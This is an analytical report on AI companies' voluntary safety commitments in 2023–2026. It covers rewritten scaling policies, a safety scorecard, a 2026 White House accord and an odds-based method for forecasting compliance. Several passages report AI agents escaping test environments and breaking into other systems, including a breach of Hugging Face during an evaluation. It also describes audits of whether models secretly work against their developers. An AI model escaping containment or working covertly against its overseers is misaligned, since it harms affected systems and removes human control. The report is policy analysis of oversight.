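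The original promise was also weaker than many people thought because, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it always had an escape clause. The 2023 clause covered only an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think admitting this is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not follow.

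They also see a drawback to dropping the promise to pause. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal if the company had promised to pause, but probably would not if it had only published a report calling the risk unacceptable. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments.

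Anthropic changed its promise to pause before the promise came due. No public evidence shows that the company reached the point where it would have had to pause. But the promise mattered only if pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it because it expected that to happen. Anyone who relied on the promise in 2023 now has a much weaker commitment than the one they were offered.

Anthropic dropped a less well-known requirement in the same rewrite. If a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in detail, in writing, how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, but said it was becoming difficult to be confident. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. The rewrite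 came two weeks after that conclusion and also replaced the threshold with a higher one.

The rewritten policy relies more on public goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. By April 2, five weeks after the rewrite, the company had achieved two of these goals. One was to launch ambitious research projects on security, which is much easier than achieving the security they are meant to produce. Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Later in April, it also tightened one part of the policy by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

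### OpenAI's limits on risky models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has also become more flexible. The company had said it would not release a model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it said it would consider releasing "high" risk models with suitable safeguards, and "critical" risk models if a rival had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025).

The change is smaller than those labels imply. Under the original framework, OpenAI measured risk after safeguards, so it could already release a dangerous model if the safeguards worked well enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as stricter about what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. The clause about rivals does loosen the framework. However, The Decoder reports that OpenAI may use it only if overall risk does not increase, which the company would presumably judge for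 itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework faced a serious test in the summer of 2026, after the company's models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security evaluation. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company paused some frontier training, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

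OpenAI publicly gave its own model the worst rating available and slowed some of its work. This is some of the best evidence that a safety framework can accompany a decision with significant downsides for the company. But the breach had given OpenAI other reasons to act, including embarrassment and the risk of new laws, so the framework may not have been the cause.

OpenAI also began to rewrite the framework that August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). An update makes sense after an unexpected failure, but it also means that the company was revising its rules just as a model reached the highest threshold in those rules.

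The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which was behind the framework, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*). A company can weaken a framework without changing its wording by moving the staff who apply it, and comparing documents would not reveal this.

### The 2026 scorecard

For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic did best with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, so it misses the events of that summer.

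These grades measure how good a company's practices are, not whether it keeps its promises, so a company that promised very little and did all of it would still fail. The institute relies on public documents and a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer, and it cannot verify what companies report. As Axios notes, the institute has long campaigned for stronger action against AI risks, and several of the experts share its concerns.

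The index's findings about changed promises depend less on opinion, because readers can compare the documents themselves. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board", but the order of events only partly supports this. Anthropic broadened its escape clause first, OpenAI added its clause about rivals six months later, and Anthropic's rewrite came ten months after that.

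If each company's safety promise depends on what its rivals do, one careless company can release all the others from their promises, a problem similar to free-riding.

The index also found weaknesses in how companies apply their frameworks. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and the company disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after its staff had been using it widely. The reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind can stop a release that executives want.

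### Which commitments companies kept

The table sorts the main commitments by what has happened to them so far. The cost ratings are rough judgements, since companies do not publish what their promises cost.

| Commitment | Result so far | Specificity | Cost | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do (White House) | Kept | Vague | Low | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Kept by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, late at xAI, broken by Mistral and Zhipu | Exact | Low | Yes |
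| Reward outsiders who report flaws (White House) | Partly kept | Vague | Low | Yes |
| Report on new models (Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Partly kept, three weeks after release | No deadline | Low | Yes |
| Let the UK test models before release | Partly kept, with one of four giving access by April 2024 | Vague | Moderate | Mostly not |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic) | Changed | Clear action, unclear trigger | Very high | Partly |
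| Release nothing above medium risk (OpenAI) | Changed | Clear rule, judged by OpenAI | High | Partly |
| Give alignment 20% of computing power (OpenAI) | Impossible to tell | Exact share of a secret total | High | No |
| Secure model weights (White House) | Impossible to tell for most | Vague | High | No |

The promises that AI companies have kept required little of them. Writing a safety framework takes a small team a few months, while pausing development could make a company lose its place in the market. Most of the more demanding promises were changed or became impossible to check. Pledges in other industries also succeeded most often when they required little beyond what companies were already doing.

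Companies openly broke very few promises, partly because they can rewrite their own frameworks without anyone's consent. All four leading American companies in the index have retreated from their original commitments on pausing.

The kept promises were also easier to see, but this is partly true by definition, because outsiders can only confirm promises they can observe. Visibility alone did not ensure that companies kept a promise. Anyone could read the terms of the companies' reward programmes, yet half of the White House signatories scored zero for them.

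Specificity is a less consistent predictor. The Seoul promise specified an exact product and date, which is why Mistral and Zhipu are the clearest failures in the table. Companies "kept" the promise to report what their models can do partly because it was so vague that almost any report would count.

Anthropic's policy described its second and third levels of safeguards in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. The company put the third level into effect in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost, and abandoned the plan for higher levels in 2026. The higher levels would also have been far more expensive, so this case doesn't show whether Anthropic kept the third-level promise because it was detailed or because it was less expensive to keep.

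## Estimating whether current AI safety commitments will be kept

An analyst can forecast whether an AI company will keep a safety commitment by starting with how often companies have kept similar promises, then adjusting for six things: how specific the commitment is, who verifies it, what the company would lose by breaking it, how easily the company can amend it, whether attention to it will last, and how expensive it is to keep.

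The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance is odds of 1, an 80% chance is odds of 4, and a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. The analyst multiplies the starting odds by one weight for each of the six:

odds of keeping the promise = base-rate odds × specificity × verification × cost of breach × ease of amendment × attention × cost of performing

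A weight of 1 means the promise is typical of the comparison group on that point. Weights above 1 raise the odds, and weights below 1 lower them. Dividing the final odds by one plus the final odds converts them back into a chance. Unlike adding percentage points, this method cannot produce a chance above 100%.

### Choosing the base rate and the weights

Past AI pledges are a closer comparison than subsidy deals, which usually put money at stake. Four of the seven companies graded by the Future of Life Institute met the Seoul deadline for a safety framework, and the companies that signed the White House commitments scored an average of 52% based on what they disclosed. Neither figure directly measures how often companies keep their promises, but both support a starting estimate of about 50%, or odds of 1. Most of those promises required little of the companies, so the odds for a more demanding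 promise should be multiplied by a number well below 1.

| Question | Weight if the answer is bad | Weight if the answer is good |
|---|---|---|
| Does the promise state an action, a date and a way of counting? | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Can an outsider check it? | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Would breaking it hurt the company? | 0.7 | 2 |
| Is it hard for the company to change the terms alone? | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Will somebody be watching at the deadline? | 0.8 | 1.25 |
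| Is it cheap to keep? | 0.2 | 2 |

These weights are judgements, and nobody has measured them for AI companies. They roughly match the adjustments suggested for other industries. Raising a 40% chance to 45%, as for lasting attention, corresponds to a weight of about 1.2, and raising a 20% chance to 35%, as for a credible threat of regulation, corresponds to a weight of about 2. Cost has the widest range because industry pledges that required little extra effort did much better than demanding ones.

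### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Elon Musk signed for xAI and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, alongside Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google's Sundar Pichai. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but not this accord.

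The accord is two pages long, one of them for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It describes four layers of control, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of the wording:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
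- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later, but it creates no regulatory requirements and states no penalty for a breach. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

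It also had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House announced some after its AI task force met the companies. (The December list of companies names SpaceX, xAI's owner, instead of xAI.) By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said only that companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out on December 6 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

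### Three forecasts

Some of the accord's promises are much harder to keep than others, and the companies' own safety frameworks go further than the accord. Three forecasts for a typical signatory show the range.

In the first, the company has engaged an outside auditor or evaluator by December 31, 2026. In the second, that auditor has been able to choose what to test, including unreleased models and training records, and has published its main findings by the end of 2027. By that date, the company has also fixed the serious problems the auditor reported. In the third, the company's staff judge that a profitable new model is too dangerous to release under its safety framework, and the company holds it back for at least six months while a rival sells something similar.

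| | Hire an auditor | Give real access and act on findings | Hold back a profitable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate odds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Specificity | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Verification | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Cost of breach | 1.3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ease of amendment | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 1.25 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cost of performing | 2 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Final odds | 7.0 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Chance | 88% | 25% | 10% |

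### Hiring an auditor by the deadline

This promise specifies an action and a date less than a month after the announcement, which leaves little time to forget or renegotiate it. An audit contract also costs a frontier AI company very little compared with training a model.

A company that missed the date would face no penalty, but it would annoy officials it deals with constantly. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders had already warned AI companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Two of the officials involved, Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, and the task force's 120 days last until the middle of February. Officials should therefore still be paying attention at both deadlines.

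Anthropic and OpenAI have in effect met this commitment already. In October, Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also using SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16 and said that this fulfilled its commitments under the accord. The chance that these two companies will keep the commitment is more like 97%. The remaining doubt is mostly about definitions, since the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator" but the December statement mentions only an auditor.

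The chance that all six companies manage it is lower, at about 55% if the other four each have an 88% chance and their results are independent. But the companies negotiate together and none will want to be the only one late, so roughly two in three is more reasonable.

### Giving the auditor real access and acting on its findings

A company can satisfy the first promise by having an auditor read a few documents. The accord requires an assessment of whether the controls work but doesn't define what the auditor may see, and each company negotiates that access itself.

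OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors are useful evidence because some of their terms are public. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes them at length. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, is sending six people to work within OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

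The terms are weaker for what employees tell the assessors. Apollo can't publish findings based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This is a sensible protection because it lets readers see that a company is being obstructive, though they still wouldn't learn what the employee had said.

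METR may set its own priorities, but its first assessment covers a single training run. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. (He still welcomes it.)

The November agreements also fall short of Sam Altman's September 12 pledge that OpenAI would match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. They offer "some of the same internal resources" that researchers use, depending on the evaluation. Mowshowitz concludes that this probably meets the accord but not the pledge. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it may still widen access. For now, an analyst should score the two commitments separately, as with an amended subsidy contract, and rate OpenAI as on course to meet the accord but behind on the pledge.

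It is harder to observe whether a company acts on an auditor's findings than whether it gives the auditor access. An auditor who leaves after four months may never learn whether the company fixed the problem, and the accord leaves follow-up to a committee of the company's own board. A company can also dispute the auditor's judgement. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have already been attacked over their ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to have expertise, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Few organisations have both the expertise and the independence, and METR is working with Anthropic and OpenAI at the same time.

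One way to check the 25% estimate is to split the promise in two. If half of the companies give auditors real access, and half of those fix what the auditors find, then 25% do both. The estimate for Anthropic should be higher than for the typical signatory, perhaps 40%, because it has begun giving access and METR will publish its results.

### Holding back a profitable model

No signatory promised in the accord to withhold a model. A company must ensure that identified problems are "remediated", but it could argue that it can do this after release. The relevant promises are in the companies' safety frameworks, which the companies can rewrite. All four leading American companies have already loosened what their frameworks say about pausing.

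A company that withholds its best model for six months loses the sales, and probably some customers and researchers, while the rival keeps improving. These losses could be enormous, and the company can avoid them without openly breaking its word. It can judge that the model falls just below the threshold, change the threshold, or decide that a new safeguard is good enough. Outsiders would struggle to prove bad faith in any of these cases.

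The federal government can't stop the release either. A June 2026 executive order lets agencies examine powerful models before launch, but the review is voluntary and gives them no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

A company that knowingly released a dangerous model would risk lawsuits, new laws and a scandal much worse than one over a missed deadline for hiring an auditor, so the cost of breach has more weight in this forecast than in the other two. OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, which shows that a company will accept some delay. But a few weeks' delay while engineers improve the safeguards is far cheaper than giving up six months of sales.

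The estimate depends heavily on whether a competitor has a similar model. If none does, the company loses much less by waiting, and raising the cost weight from 0.25 to 1 to reflect this would lift the estimate from 10% to about 31%. A limited release to vetted customers is much more likely than complete withholding because the company can still earn money from it, so a forecaster should treat it as a separate outcome.

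### How much the weights matter

The odds that a company will hire an auditor are about 64 times the odds that it will hold back the model. The difference in the cost of keeping each commitment accounts for a factor of eight, and the other five weights together account for the remaining factor of eight.

| Assumption | Hire an auditor | Give real access and act on findings | Hold back a profitable model |
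|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 88% | 25% | 10% |
| Base rate of 30% | 75% | 12% | 5% |
| Base rate of 65% | 93% | 38% | 17% |
| Every weight half as strong | 73% | 36% | 25% |
| Cost of performing ignored | 78% | 32% | 31% |

Halving a weight's strength means taking its square root, so 2 becomes about 1.4 and 0.25 becomes 0.5. This row matters because the six questions overlap. A specific promise is usually easier to verify and harder to amend quietly, so giving all three traits full weight partly counts the same advantage three times. If the overlap is large, 25% is a better estimate than 10% for the third forecast.

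If an analyst considers only a commitment's wording and the checks on it, as in the last row, companies look about as likely to give real access as to hold back a model, which seems clearly wrong.

Hiring an auditor comes first in every row. The exact percentages are much less certain, and it would be more honest to report the third as between 5% and 25% than as 10%.

### Which promises the law now backs

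Some safety promises are now partly required by law. California, New York and the European Union require large AI developers to publish or document how they manage severe risks, and to report serious incidents.

| Law | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
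| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models, and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 comes closest to enforcing a company's own promises. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must follow the framework it publishes, and it may not make materially misleading statements about whether it has done so. But it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can avoid violating the law by weakening a promise before breaking it.

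The EU's code of practice, published in 2025, gives companies a recognised but voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Under its safety chapter, companies should use independent outside evaluators in most cases and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way. The code supports the second and third forecasts more directly than anything in the two American laws, though companies still make the first judgement about which risks are acceptable.

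Enforcement has barely begun. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The two disagreed about when the framework called for those safeguards, so vague wording can protect a company even when a law backs its promise. New York's law has not yet taken effect. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers, and on December 4 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems.

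As a rough comparison of the fines, suppose a company has $30 billion in annual turnover and expects a new model to earn $200 million a month. California's maximum fine for one violation equals less than four hours of that model's revenue. The EU's maximum would be $900 million, or four and a half months of revenue. If the company sees a 20% chance of having to pay the EU maximum, the expected fine is $180 million, which is less than one month of the model's revenue.

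The Commission can also order a model withdrawn from the European market, which might worry a company more than the fine. An analyst could account for this by raising the third forecast's cost-of-breach weight from 1.5 to 2, but that lifts the chance only from 10% to 13%. The laws matter more for inexpensive duties such as publishing a framework, where even a small fine and some bad publicity can outweigh the cost of complying.

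### Where the comparison with subsidies breaks down

Much of the evidence about corporate promises comes from promises about factories and jobs. AI differs from those cases in at least four ways, some of which make companies more likely to keep their commitments and others less likely.

Six signatories are easier to watch than several hundred subsidised employers, which should help with visible promises such as hiring an auditor. But the government can't easily replace a leading AI company, which gives the company bargaining power much like Foxconn's in Wisconsin. A single careless rival could also lead the other companies to break costly promises.

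AI companies and the government deal with each other repeatedly, which should make the companies more likely to keep their promises. A manufacturer may want one grant in a decade, while an AI company constantly wants contracts, permits for data centres and favourable rules. But the government also needs the companies. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the National Security Agency was reportedly using an Anthropic model in April 2026 even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. If one agency punishes a company while another uses its product, the threat of losing future business is less convincing.

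Political ties may further weaken the accord. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). There is no evidence that the donation affected the accord, but listed companies that had donated to state campaigns and won subsidies in re-election years met their job targets less often, so it is reasonable to treat the donation as a mild bad sign.

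Competition among AI companies is stronger and faster than in most subsidised industries. This lowers the estimated chance that they will keep any promise that delays a product, but hardly affects the estimate for a promise to form a committee. Competition could raise the estimate where business customers demand evidence of safety before they buy.

Compliance is also hard to observe, since nobody outside an AI company can see a training run or a warning that managers ignored. This makes companies less likely to keep their commitments, and it makes their record look better than it is because breaches go unnoticed. Government secrecy adds to the problem. The advocacy group ARI (2026) published a coalition letter asking Trump to release the confidential framework that agencies use to review new models. Evaluators working inside the companies could do more than any other measure in the accord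 to make compliance visible, if they can report what they find.

The first two differences probably outweigh the others when a promise costs little to keep and outsiders can easily see whether it was kept, so AI companies may keep more of these promises than the subsidy record suggests. They will probably keep fewer than the record suggests when a promise is expensive or hard for outsiders to check.

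### The case for voluntary commitments, and the case against

Speed is the best argument for the accord. OpenAI had signed agreements with outside assessors within seven weeks of the White House ceremony. Legislators would have needed much longer and might have written the wrong rules, because evaluators are still working out how to audit a frontier model. Companies can try several arrangements, and Congress can then require the ones that work. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

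Voluntary promises can also go further than politicians would require. No American law required Anthropic to give METR employee-like access, and Anthropic's pledge led Altman to make one too. Competition between companies can occasionally raise standards as well as lower them.

The case against such promises is that a company can abandon one once it becomes expensive to keep, which is when the promise matters most. The accord also doesn't apply to companies that never signed it, and it may make legislation less likely. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation, and the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Public opinion might offset these weaknesses. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not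 done enough to prevent serious harm.

The objection is much stronger for the third promise than for the first. Little is lost if a company hires its auditor in February instead of December, but no fine or clawback can undo the damage if it releases a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. A 10% chance of restraint is far too low to rely on, and even 88% would be a poor safeguard against a harm of that size. Governments can reasonably use voluntary promises to develop auditing methods, but they need legal power to block a release if they want to be confident that a company will hold back a dangerous model.
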